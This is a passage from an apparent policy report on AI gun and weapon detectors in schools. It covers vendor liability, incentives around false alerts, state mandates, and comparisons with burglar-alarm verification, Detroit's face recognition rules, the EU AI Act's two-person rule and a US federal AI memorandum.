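Henin's lawyers treat the new wording as an implicit admission that the old wording was misleading, but a jury may never hear about the change. Lawyer Timothy Pastore explains in *AI Gun Detection on Trial* (Security Business, 2026) that courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof of liability, because companies would otherwise be afraid to make them. The same reasoning could protect a vendor that adds a warning about false alerts, since the warning benefits other schools whether or not the company should have given it earlier.

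Omnilert says its software did not malfunction. In a statement reprinted in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company says the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the one in the cafeteria was pointing at a different part of the room. The software later flagged guns drawn by police officers, which Omnilert offers as proof that it worked.

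According to the complaint, the district's spokesperson gave another reason, that the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". No software could have found a gun outside the camera's view, but if the gun was in view and too far away, the software had a range limit that Omnilert could have measured and told the district about.

Pastore notes that Omnilert could be liable for not disclosing such limits even if its software worked as designed. The company told Undark that it has since recommended enabling gun detection on all eligible cameras where feasible. What it recommended to Nashville in 2023 could therefore matter more to the case than whether its software recognized a gun that day.

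### Omnilert's case for flagging anything doubtful

Omnilert now discusses false alerts openly. Its *Human Foundation of AI Gun Detection Systems* restates the company's policy of sending doubtful images to people rather than risk "missing a real firearm". It attributes false alerts to design choices and "workflow ownership" as well as detection accuracy, and discusses them under the heading of shared responsibility.

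Flagging more objects is reasonable if good reviewers can filter out the extra false alerts, but Omnilert doesn't always supply the reviewers. Whoever receives the detections has to interpret the objects, handle uncertainty and, in Omnilert's words, "de-escalate safely". A customer that reviews detections itself needs to know how many doubtful images to expect and how accurately its reviewers must judge them.

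Omnilert's marketing is less specific. On its "Why Omnilert?" page, Omnilert says that training its software on real footage gives "more reliable detection, fewer false positives", but it gives no error rate and names no product for comparison. On another page, it quotes a different company's vice president of product praising the software's "low false positive rate", again without giving the rate. The law professor Michele Gilman told Eberhart that Omnilert's accuracy claims "don't seem borne out by real-world use". An error rate measured on school cameras would be better evidence of accuracy than the slogan or the testimonial.

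### How each kind of error affects sales

A camera vendor also has a commercial reason to prefer false alerts to missed guns. Henin is seeking triple damages over a missed gun, but most false alerts cost the vendor little, especially if the customer pays the person who dismisses them. The Kenwood lawsuit could raise that cost.

A scanner company, by contrast, is under pressure to reduce false alarms. Each one holds up a student in front of the school staff who will decide whether to renew the contract. A missed weapon hurts the company more than a false alarm only if someone finds out about it, and a missed knife usually goes unnoticed. Since Evolv sold Express partly on speed, it had a reason to favour settings that stop fewer people, which would fit the allegation that Express missed weapons at average settings.

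These are reasons to expect vendors to favour one error over the other, but they don't prove that sales pressure changed any product. Vendors don't publish their thresholds or when they change them. Omnilert's records, for example, would show whether it lowered its threshold after the Antioch shooting and whether false alerts then increased.

A vendor may lose little business even after a widely reported failure. City & State reports that Utica replaced the Evolv scanners at the school where the stabbing happened but kept them in its other schools. Nashville put Omnilert's software on more cameras after the Antioch shooting and also bought Evolv scanners. Adding cameras makes sense if coverage was the problem, but a customer that buys more from a vendor after a failure puts limited pressure on it to publish error rates.

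Investors can also put pressure on a company. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse lists a lawsuit, filed in March 2024, in which shareholders allege that Evolv overstated how well its products worked. The shareholders want compensation for a fall in the share price, so a payment to them wouldn't reimburse a school for the guards it hired.

Reviewers are also expensive. Baltimore County's monitoring, for example, costs $560,000 a year. ZeroEyes employs its own analysts, so it pays for the time they spend on unnecessary detections. When an Omnilert customer reviews its own alerts, the customer bears that cost. One would expect vendors that pay for review to try harder to reduce false alerts, and those that don't to leave more checking to schools. But nobody has published a comparison of alerts under the two arrangements, so it's unclear whether this happens.

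### Contracts and state laws

Competitive bidding could force vendors to disclose more, since a district can require every bidder to submit the same test results. Some buyers may skip bidding by using a sole-source document, which states that only one company offers what they need. IPVM has accused Evolv of deceiving customers with such a document. If Evolv's Express is essentially a metal detector, as the FTC alleged, that claim is weak, because many companies sell metal detectors. But the accusation concerns a single document and doesn't show how many schools skipped bidding or whether they would have learned more from competing bids.

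Districts also buy scanners they have reason to doubt. In 2023 Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, Kentucky, agreed to spend $11.7 million over two years on Evolv scanners for all its middle and high schools. Louisville Public Media reported at the time that the FTC was investigating the company's marketing. The district may have thought that an imperfect scanner was better than none, so the purchase doesn't prove that anyone misled it.

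Vendors also lobby lawmakers. *Brandished Gun Detection Without Bias*, a ZeroEyes handout on the Iowa legislature's website, emphasizes the company's designation under the SAFETY Act. This federal law limits a company's liability if its approved anti-terrorism product fails in a terrorist attack. A state could favour ZeroEyes without naming it by paying only for products with that designation. The designation could also reduce what ZeroEyes owes if it misses a gun, but only if the attack counts as terrorism. The handout is evidence that ZeroEyes lobbied, but it doesn't show that Iowa adopted such a rule.

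A requirement to screen students at every school would create far more demand than any single contract. Blad described the position of three bills in late March 2026:

| State | Position in late March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Georgia | Passed by the House; a committee hearing took place on 23 March |
| South Carolina | No vote by either full chamber |
| Rhode Island | No vote by either full chamber |

All three legislatures normally finish their sessions by the end of June, so by December 2026 each bill should have either passed or lapsed. Blad's account is too early to show which. The Georgia bill would have let schools use ordinary metal detectors and handheld wands instead of buying AI systems, although lawmakers mostly discussed AI.

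A mandate makes it easier to sell a detector without publishing its error rates, because schools must buy something by a deadline. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring independent test results before a purchase. Mandates can also leave too little money for the people who check alerts. Kenneth Trump, the school safety consultant quoted earlier, told Blad that states may pay for the equipment but overlook software contracts, upkeep and staff. Georgia lawmakers said districts could use existing safety grants, but an official in Cobb County, which has 109 schools, said many districts had already committed that money to school police. A school that can afford a scanner but not enough guards will probably search less carefully, though nobody has measured this under a mandate.

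### The case for deploying early

The Georgia bill's sponsor, Chuck Efstration, represents the area around Apalachee High School, where four people died in a shooting in September 2024. He argued that a state still protects a courthouse even though someone could leave a door open. Shootings could continue while schools wait for perfect detectors, and imperfect ones do find guns. In March 2026, Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old student after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack. Granite's officials also reported that students brought fewer weapons to school after the scanners arrived, though the drop could have other causes.

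Trump wants a "tactical pause" before states require detection. He told Blad that schools don't have secure areas as airports do, and that running these systems properly takes a lot of staff and training. Older equipment also depends on the people running it. In Dallas in April 2024, a student walked through a school's metal detectors and later shot a classmate, which police blamed on human error. A year later, another student shot and wounded four people at the same school after a classmate let him in through a locked side door. Screening may still be useful, but these failures show that a better scanner can achieve little if the people around it make mistakes.

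The most direct response to Efstration is that the wait for error rates need not be long. If testers carried one kind of knife through a scanner 300 times without a miss, they could be about 95% confident that the scanner misses fewer than 1% of such knives carried the same way. This would take five hours at one walk-through a minute. Covering many weapons, bags and settings might take weeks. A school with 1,000 students could estimate its false alarm rate in a week or two of ordinary mornings.

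A camera system needs a different test, in which someone carries a replica gun through each room of the empty school. This test could have shown, before the shooting at Antioch, that the cameras didn't cover part of the cafeteria.

Another argument for early deployment is that detectors improve with data from real schools. Omnilert says that varied lighting, movement and cluttered backgrounds make real footage better for training than artificial images. This is plausible, and Undark reports that detection algorithms are more accurate and produce fewer false positives than earlier versions. IPVM also mentions Motorola's claim that Evolv reduced false alarms on eyeglass cases, the kind of mistake that daily use quickly exposes.

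Training on field data probably reduces false alerts more than it reduces missed guns. Every day, cameras record thousands of harmless objects, and reviewers label the ones that the software mistakes for guns. Real guns are rare, and when the software misses one, reviewers can't label it unless someone discovers the miss another way. Vendors still need staged footage to train the software to detect more guns.

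Vendors could test this argument by measuring both error rates for each version of their software on the same set of recordings and publishing the results. If field data help as much as vendors say, the rates should fall from one version to the next. Without those figures, a school can't tell whether the software has improved or whether the school is helping to develop a product that isn't ready.

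A vendor can collect field data without officers being sent on unconfirmed alerts. A school can install the software early and, for the first few months, send its alerts only to trained reviewers, who call the police if they confirm a gun. The vendor gets the same footage and labels as it would if every alert also went to police. The school learns how many false alerts to expect, and footage of a phone or a bag of chips mistaken for a gun goes into the training data without bringing armed officers to a student.

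## Verification rules for burglar alarms, face recognition and public-sector AI

A school that has reviewers check gun alerts before calling the police usually does so by choice, because hardly any law requires it. Cities have much more experience with rules for checking burglar alarms. Nearly all of these alarms are false, and some police forces send nobody until someone has verified the alarm. Police who use face recognition have rules too, and Detroit adopted stricter ones after its police arrested the wrong people.

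### Two ways to check a burglar alarm

Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020) report in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* that 94% to 99% of American police responses to burglar alarms are to false alarms. Usually someone has entered the wrong code or a sensor has malfunctioned. Each response takes two officers about 20 minutes.

Enhanced call verification, the milder check, requires the alarm company to try at least two phone numbers before asking for police, according to FARA's *Enhanced Call Verification* (2024). The company calls the building first. If no responsible person answers, it calls a number where it can reach someone when the owner is away. If the owner says they set off the alarm by mistake, the company does not request police.

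SDM, a security trade magazine, reports that this typically cuts false dispatches by 30% to 50%. In another article, it quotes a director of the Security Industry Alarm Coalition who puts the reduction at 60%. Both figures come from the industry, but even if they are right, most police trips would still be for false alarms. If 200 of every 10,000 alarms are real, removing half of the false ones raises the share of real alarms from 2% to about 4%.

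Under verified response, police attend only after someone has confirmed a break-in. Usually a guard or the owner visits the building to check, though a remote camera can also confirm it, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, police chiefs said in 2012 that a second alarm activation indicating movement inside the building could also count as confirmation.

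The two rules differ most when nobody can tell whether the alarm is real. If both phone calls go unanswered, police respond under enhanced call verification, but under verified response they wait until someone finds signs of a break-in. A school has to make the same choice when its reviewers can neither confirm nor dismiss a blurred image.

Verified response doesn't apply to holdup, duress and panic alarms, so police still answer those without a check. This exception matters for gun alerts because lives may be at stake, as with a panic alarm. But a gun alert is raised by a machine, like a burglar alarm, and no person has reported a threat.

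### Results in Salt Lake City and elsewhere

Salt Lake City, Utah, introduced verified response on 1 December 2000. Private guards took over the first visit to an alarm, usually for $35, and police gave top priority to break-ins that a guard had confirmed. The table uses police data from Blackstone and colleagues. Response time runs from dispatch to arrival.

| Year | Police responses to alarms | Average response time, top-priority calls | Burglaries |
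|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (before the rule) | 9,439 | 12 min 4 s | 2,169 |
| 2001 | 898 | 11 min 12 s | 2,209 |
| 2002 | 803 | 5 min 32 s | 2,512 |
| 2005 | 577 | 4 min 10 s | 2,172 |
| 2016 | 350 | 6 min 8 s | 1,727 |

The rule clearly reduced police trips to alarms, which fell by 90% in the first year and never returned to their earlier level. Its effect on response times is less certain, because they fell by less than a minute in 2001 and then halved in 2002. At two officers for 20 minutes each, 8,500 fewer trips would save about 5,700 officer-hours a year, or the work of roughly three full-time officers in a patrol force of about 200. That seems too little to halve the response time by itself. Blackstone and colleagues mention that highway construction may have eased traffic, but also note that the city had fewer patrol officers in 2001 than in 2000.

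Other accounts give smaller improvements. The Salt Lake City Police Department claims a gain of nearly one minute on high-priority emergency calls. The city's entry in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Excellence in Problem-Oriented Policing* (2001) reports that average times for high-priority calls fell from five minutes to three in the first nine months. The accounts give different starting points, so their figures can't all be based on the same measure.

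Blackstone and colleagues compared burglaries in Salt Lake City with a weighted average of cities that had not adopted the rule, giving the most weight to Evansville, Indiana, and Stockton, California. Salt Lake City had about 560 fewer burglaries a year than predicted from this comparison, a difference equal to 26% of its total in 2000. But its actual count averaged about 2,070 a year from 2001 to 2016, only 4% below 2000. Most of the 26% therefore reflects a predicted rise that didn't happen, and the prediction could be wrong if burglaries rose in the comparison cities for local reasons. Blackstone and colleagues don't claim that the rule caused the difference. Their figures give little reason to think it caused a lasting rise in burglaries, though the count rose by 16% in the first two years.

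Police found 64 of the alarms they answered in 2000 to be valid, but only five in 2001. Break-ins that guards confirmed may have been recorded as burglary calls instead. If not, the rule kept police away from many real burglaries as well as false alarms. Most of the alarm calls that police still answered were panic, robbery and duress alarms, and about 99% of those calls were false too. Exempting alarms that might involve a threat to life therefore left police with calls about as unreliable as the gun alerts in the earlier worked example.

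Milwaukee adopted verified response in September 2004, and false alarms reported to police fell from 16,343 in the year before to 662 in the year after. In Dallas they fell by 45% in a year, but in Broomfield, Colorado, they fell by only 7% in two years. A senior police official in Broomfield told Blackstone and colleagues that the city rarely fined anyone for a false alarm and let officers answer alarms when they weren't busy. A rule evidently achieves little if police can ignore it, as happened in Baltimore County when officers went to Kenwood on a cancelled alert. The three cities supplied figures only for false alarms, so their data don't show whether response times or burglaries changed.

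The check in Salt Lake City probably didn't delay help for most burglary victims. According to Governing, guards arrived in six to 13 minutes on average, while police had been taking 40. Police are unlikely to take 40 minutes to respond to a gun alert, so a school can't count on a similar gain. But school staff are already in the building and can look at a live camera or walk to a window sooner than any guard could arrive.

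### What the alarm industry objected to

SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, a column written after five years of the Salt Lake City rule, argues that crime was no lower, police were no less overworked and people felt no safer. The column is right about burglaries, since the city had 2,172 in 2005 and 2,169 in 2000. Its claim about workload is harder to defend, because police responses to alarms had fallen by 94%. The column instead recommends enhanced call verification, fines and better alarm panels, which it says have cut false alarms by up to 70% in some cities while police still answer every signal.

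Los Angeles chose penalties after its police chief proposed answering only verified alarms. In early 2004, 96% of the alarms that police answered there were still false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist*. Penalties can save police time by reducing the number of calls, even if that percentage doesn't change, and officials said calls had gone down.

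The industry also cited public opinion. Security Systems News' *AIREF study pans verified response* describes a survey of 515 registered voters in Salt Lake City in which 65% disapproved of the rule. An alarm-industry foundation paid for the survey, and only 20% of the voters had known about the rule, so most were judging something they had just heard about. Alarm companies also had money at stake. The city issued 62% fewer new alarm permits in the five years after the rule than in the five years before.

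The alarm industry's objection is partly about safety. People buy alarms expecting police to come, and a rule that holds police back until someone confirms a break-in will sometimes keep them from a person in danger. Salt Lake City reduced that risk by exempting panic alarms, sending guards quickly and giving confirmed break-ins top priority. A school that wants reviewers to check alerts before police are sent needs equally quick alternatives, such as locking doors during the check.

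### Grading alarms for the dispatcher

Another approach is to tell police how strong the evidence is and let them decide how to respond. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* does this for burglar alarms by having a monitoring centre give each alarm a level from 0 to 4. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits voluntary standards, approved the original version in January 2023, according to SDM's *TMA-AVS-01 Alarm Validation Standard Obtains ANSI Accreditation* (2023). The last column below is an attempt to fit gun alerts to the standard's levels.

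| Level | Meaning for a burglar alarm | Closest equivalent for a gun alert in a school |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No call to police | A reviewer sees that the object is a phone |
| 1 | Call with little or no further information | Nobody has looked at the image |
| 2 | Someone is, or very probably is, present; intent unknown | Almost any alert during the school day |
| 3 | Confirmed threat to property | Rarely relevant |
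| 4 | Confirmed threat to life | A reviewer sees someone threatening others with a gun |

The middle of the scale suits school gun alerts poorly. Level 2, which means a person is present, is useful for a closed shop at night but adds nothing at a school that is full of people all day. The scale also has no level for a possible but unconfirmed threat to life, such as an unreviewed gun alert. If such an alert were rated level 1, a police force that gave level 1 calls low priority could respond slowly to a real gun.

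The Monitoring Association wrote a separate standard for weapon and gunshot alerts. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-ATN-01 2025 Monitoring Center Notification of Active Threat Detection* gives the reason, which is that these alerts usually come from places with many people and police need to hear of them immediately. The Monitoring Association's *Active Threat (Detection) Notification (ATN) Standard* (2025) sorts them into five groups:

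- Group A is an active shooter, confirmed by a person or by software.
- Group B is a weapon that someone has confirmed.
- Group C is a weapon that a system has detected but nobody has confirmed.
- Group D covers other signs of a possible threat.
- Group E needs no call to police.

For Group C, the monitoring centre calls police first and contacts the school afterwards, which is the reverse of verified response. The standard sets no deadline for contacting the school and leaves the timing to the customer's instructions or the centre's policy. Officers could therefore reach a student before anyone has looked at the picture.

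Labelling the alert as unconfirmed could weaken the effect of a false gun report, which Paul Taylor measured in a simulator experiment. But the standard's suggested script for Group C has the operator announce an "Analytics Confirmed" threat. A dispatcher would reasonably think something had checked the detection, although Group C is for alerts that neither a person nor software has confirmed. The standard is also inconsistent about Group B, whose heading refers to a weapon confirmed by a human but whose procedure accepts confirmation by "humans or analytics". Under that procedure, a second program could move an alert into a higher group without anyone seeing the image.

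The standard can require more checking when a person spots a gun than when software does. If monitoring staff notice someone holding a gun on video, its definition calls for another person at the centre to confirm it. The centre can report a gun detected by software without that confirmation.

Other parts would help a school. If the centre calls the police and then learns there is no emergency, it must contact them to cancel. It must keep records for at least 12 months, including the details behind any decision to raise or lower an alert's group. For decisions that involved video or audio, the records must show which version of the software was running. The centre must also audit a random sample of alerts at least every 90 days, although the sample can be as small as five. If fewer than 80% of the sampled decisions were correct, it must retrain staff or fix the system, so a centre that put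 three of 15 sampled alerts in the wrong group would still pass.

The standard is voluntary, and a customer's special instructions override it. A school could use such instructions to require that a person look at every image before the centre calls the police.

### Face recognition in Detroit

Detroit's police bought face recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit. The first policy, in 2019, required analysts to verify any match and a supervisor to approve it. The ACLU of Maryland notes that the policy also stated, in capital letters, that a match was not a positive identification.

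These checks didn't prevent wrongful arrests. Police investigating a theft from a Shinola store ran a face from surveillance video through face recognition software, which returned Robert Williams as a possible match. Detectives then showed six photographs to a Shinola employee who hadn't been in the store during the theft. The employee picked Williams, and police arrested him for a crime he didn't commit. The employee could only compare the surveillance picture with the photographs, roughly as the software had already done, so this apparent second identification added no new information about who was in the store.

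Training slides from the Detroit Police Department (2021) show that by 2021 a second examiner also had to agree with the first, and everyone involved had to sign. In February 2023, police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. If staff followed the procedure, two examiners and a supervisor had approved the match. Detroit police also arrested Michael Oliver, who had tattoos covering both arms, after a false match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cites both as people who looked different from the suspect. It counts at least 14 publicly known wrongful arrests nationwide that followed face recognition errors.

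Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. For four years, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce the agreement, which is attached to its *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Detroit police may now run face recognition searches only with still images, and only when investigating serious violent crimes or home invasions. Two examiners and a supervisor must still sign each lead.

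The larger change is that, after they sign, police can't arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed by a lineup. They need additional independent and reliable evidence, and the policy's examples include phone records, DNA and eyewitness testimony. They also need an independent reason to suspect someone before putting that person in a lineup. The agreement protects rules that allow only people who witnessed the crime to view lineups, and that keep the photograph found by the software out of them.

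The examiner's report must accompany any request for a warrant. It must list anything that makes the search image unreliable, such as poor light or a partly covered face, and state how many other photographs of the matched person are in the database, which can reveal a weak match. If the database holds five photographs of a man and the software picked out only one, the resemblance may come from the angle or lighting of that picture.

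BridgeDetroit reports that searches fell to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, about 91% below 2023. Only one of the nine produced a lead, whereas about 60% of 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match. The department credits the new policy for the decline. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, but the department has no figures on how many searches led to arrests or convictions, so it's impossible to say whether the remaining matches are more reliable or how many crimes went unsolved because police searched less. The settlement required an audit of earlier arrests, which could show how often police had relied on a match and a lineup. The department said in 2026 that the audit was complete but didn't immediately provide its findings.

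### Why the second piece of evidence must be separate

If the culprit's picture isn't in the database, any match will be an innocent person who resembles them. A witness who then chooses the face in a lineup that looks most like the culprit is likely to choose the same person.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a match has a 10% chance of being correct, and a witness picks the suspect from a lineup 60% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 50% of the time if the suspect is an innocent lookalike. If the witness picks the suspect, the chance that police have the right person rises only to about 12%. Suppose instead that police check phone records, which would place a guilty suspect near the store 90% of the time and an innocent one 1% of the time. If the records place the suspect there, the chance rises to 91%. As in the earlier calculation of what a second reviewer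 adds, a second check is more valuable the more its errors differ in cause from those of the first.

Phil Mayor, a lawyer for Williams, told Fortune (2024) that police can follow a match with "old-fashioned police work" to see whether there is any reason to suspect the person. The equivalent for a gun alert would be to check another camera or ask a teacher in the corridor, while having five people approve the same blurred still would be closer to Detroit's old procedure.

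Investigators following Detroit's new procedure can also wait days for phone records, because the crime is over. A person with a real gun may be about to use it, so a school could adopt the principle of separate evidence only if it limits itself to evidence that staff can get in seconds.

### Europe's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act is probably the clearest legal requirement for more than one human check. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people from a distance by features such as their faces. An organization that uses such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

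The rule specifies how many people must check but not what evidence they must examine. Two trained employees could comply by each looking at the same pair of photographs. The Act's preamble says the two people may come from the same organization and may include the person operating the system. It also says the check shouldn't cause unnecessary delay, and that recording the separate verifications in the system's logs may be enough. "Separately" should at least mean that the second person makes their own judgment, but the rule doesn't require hiding the first person's answer from them.

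The two-person requirement applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law lifts it because lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Even if the requirement is lifted, the Act bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a remote biometric match. Detroit has a similar rule for arrests.

The two-person rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, delayed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk AI, the earlier of which applies to remote biometric identification.

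Article 14(5) doesn't cover gun detection because a gun detector recognizes an object and doesn't identify anyone. If a school used a system like Dumitru and Spînu's, which detects both faces and weapons, two people would have to confirm that a visitor was on a watchlist. The article wouldn't require anyone to confirm a gun detection, even though a mistaken gun alert is more likely to bring officers with weapons drawn.

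The Act's list of high-risk uses may still apply, because it includes AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. A detector that automatically sends police could arguably qualify, though one that only notifies a school probably wouldn't. If a detector did qualify, the Act would require general human oversight, including the ability to override the system, but wouldn't specify how many people must check an alert.

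### Rules for American public agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A gun alert that brings armed officers would seem to qualify. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

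The memorandum lets the agency decide what oversight is suitable, which could be two reviewers with a live camera or one guard with a phone. It also doesn't bind school districts, city transit agencies or local police, which buy most of the systems discussed here. The Maryland inspector general's recommendations to Baltimore County address the problem more directly, but they are advice to a single district.

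State and local rules on AI weapon alerts are scarce. No state appears to require a person to confirm a camera's gun alert before police respond. Detroit's policy on gunshot alerts, quoted in a Detroit Police Department (2025) report on ShotSpotter, bars officers from arresting someone solely because of an alert. An alert by itself also doesn't give them legal authority to enter a home or other private building. Officers must investigate further and base any arrest on all the evidence.

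That rule limits what officers may do once they arrive, but doesn't require a check before they set out. It would protect a family whose house is near the estimated location of a shot. It wouldn't clearly have protected the students at Kenwood, because police can stop, handcuff and search people without formally arresting them. A similar rule for gun alerts would need to cover detention at gunpoint too.

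### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who must check, and before what | Does the check add separate evidence? | Time allowed | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced call verification | One operator, with at least two call attempts before police dispatch | Yes, if someone who knows the building answers | No stated limit | Not stated |
| Verified response, Salt Lake City | Usually one guard, before police dispatch | Yes, signs of a break-in at the scene | No stated limit; guards averaged 6–13 minutes | Not stated |
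| Active-threat standard (ATN-01) | Nobody, before reporting an unconfirmed weapon | Only afterwards, when the centre contacts the premises | No fixed limit | At least 12 months |
| Detroit, face recognition | Two examiners and a supervisor before a lead; investigators before an arrest | Yes, before an arrest | No stated limit | Report attached to any warrant request |
| Detroit, gunshot alerts | Officers, before an arrest | Yes, through further investigation | No stated limit | Not stated |
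| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent people, before any action on the identification | Not required | No fixed limit | Logs, including who verified the match |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Left to the federal agency | Not specified | Not specified | Documentation of the agency's safeguards |

None of these rules sets a time limit for the reviewer. That hardly matters for a warrant, but someone checking a gun alert needs to know what to do when time runs out. A rule could set a limit of, say, 20 seconds, after which the dispatcher would send officers to wait nearby for the result.

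A requirement for more signatures is also the easiest to meet without improving the decision. Detroit already required several signatures before Woodruff's arrest. In Salt Lake City, one guard could settle whether a burglar alarm was real by looking at a door. Article 14(5) would be stronger for gun alerts if it required the second person to check another camera or a longer clip.

Cancellation is the step these rules cover least. Only the active-threat standard expressly requires someone to tell the police when an alert proves false, and the duty applies only to a monitoring centre that has already called them. That duty wouldn't have applied at Kenwood, where the principal prompted the call. The Lawyers' Committee has proposed that dispatchers check an alert's status, which could cover such a case.
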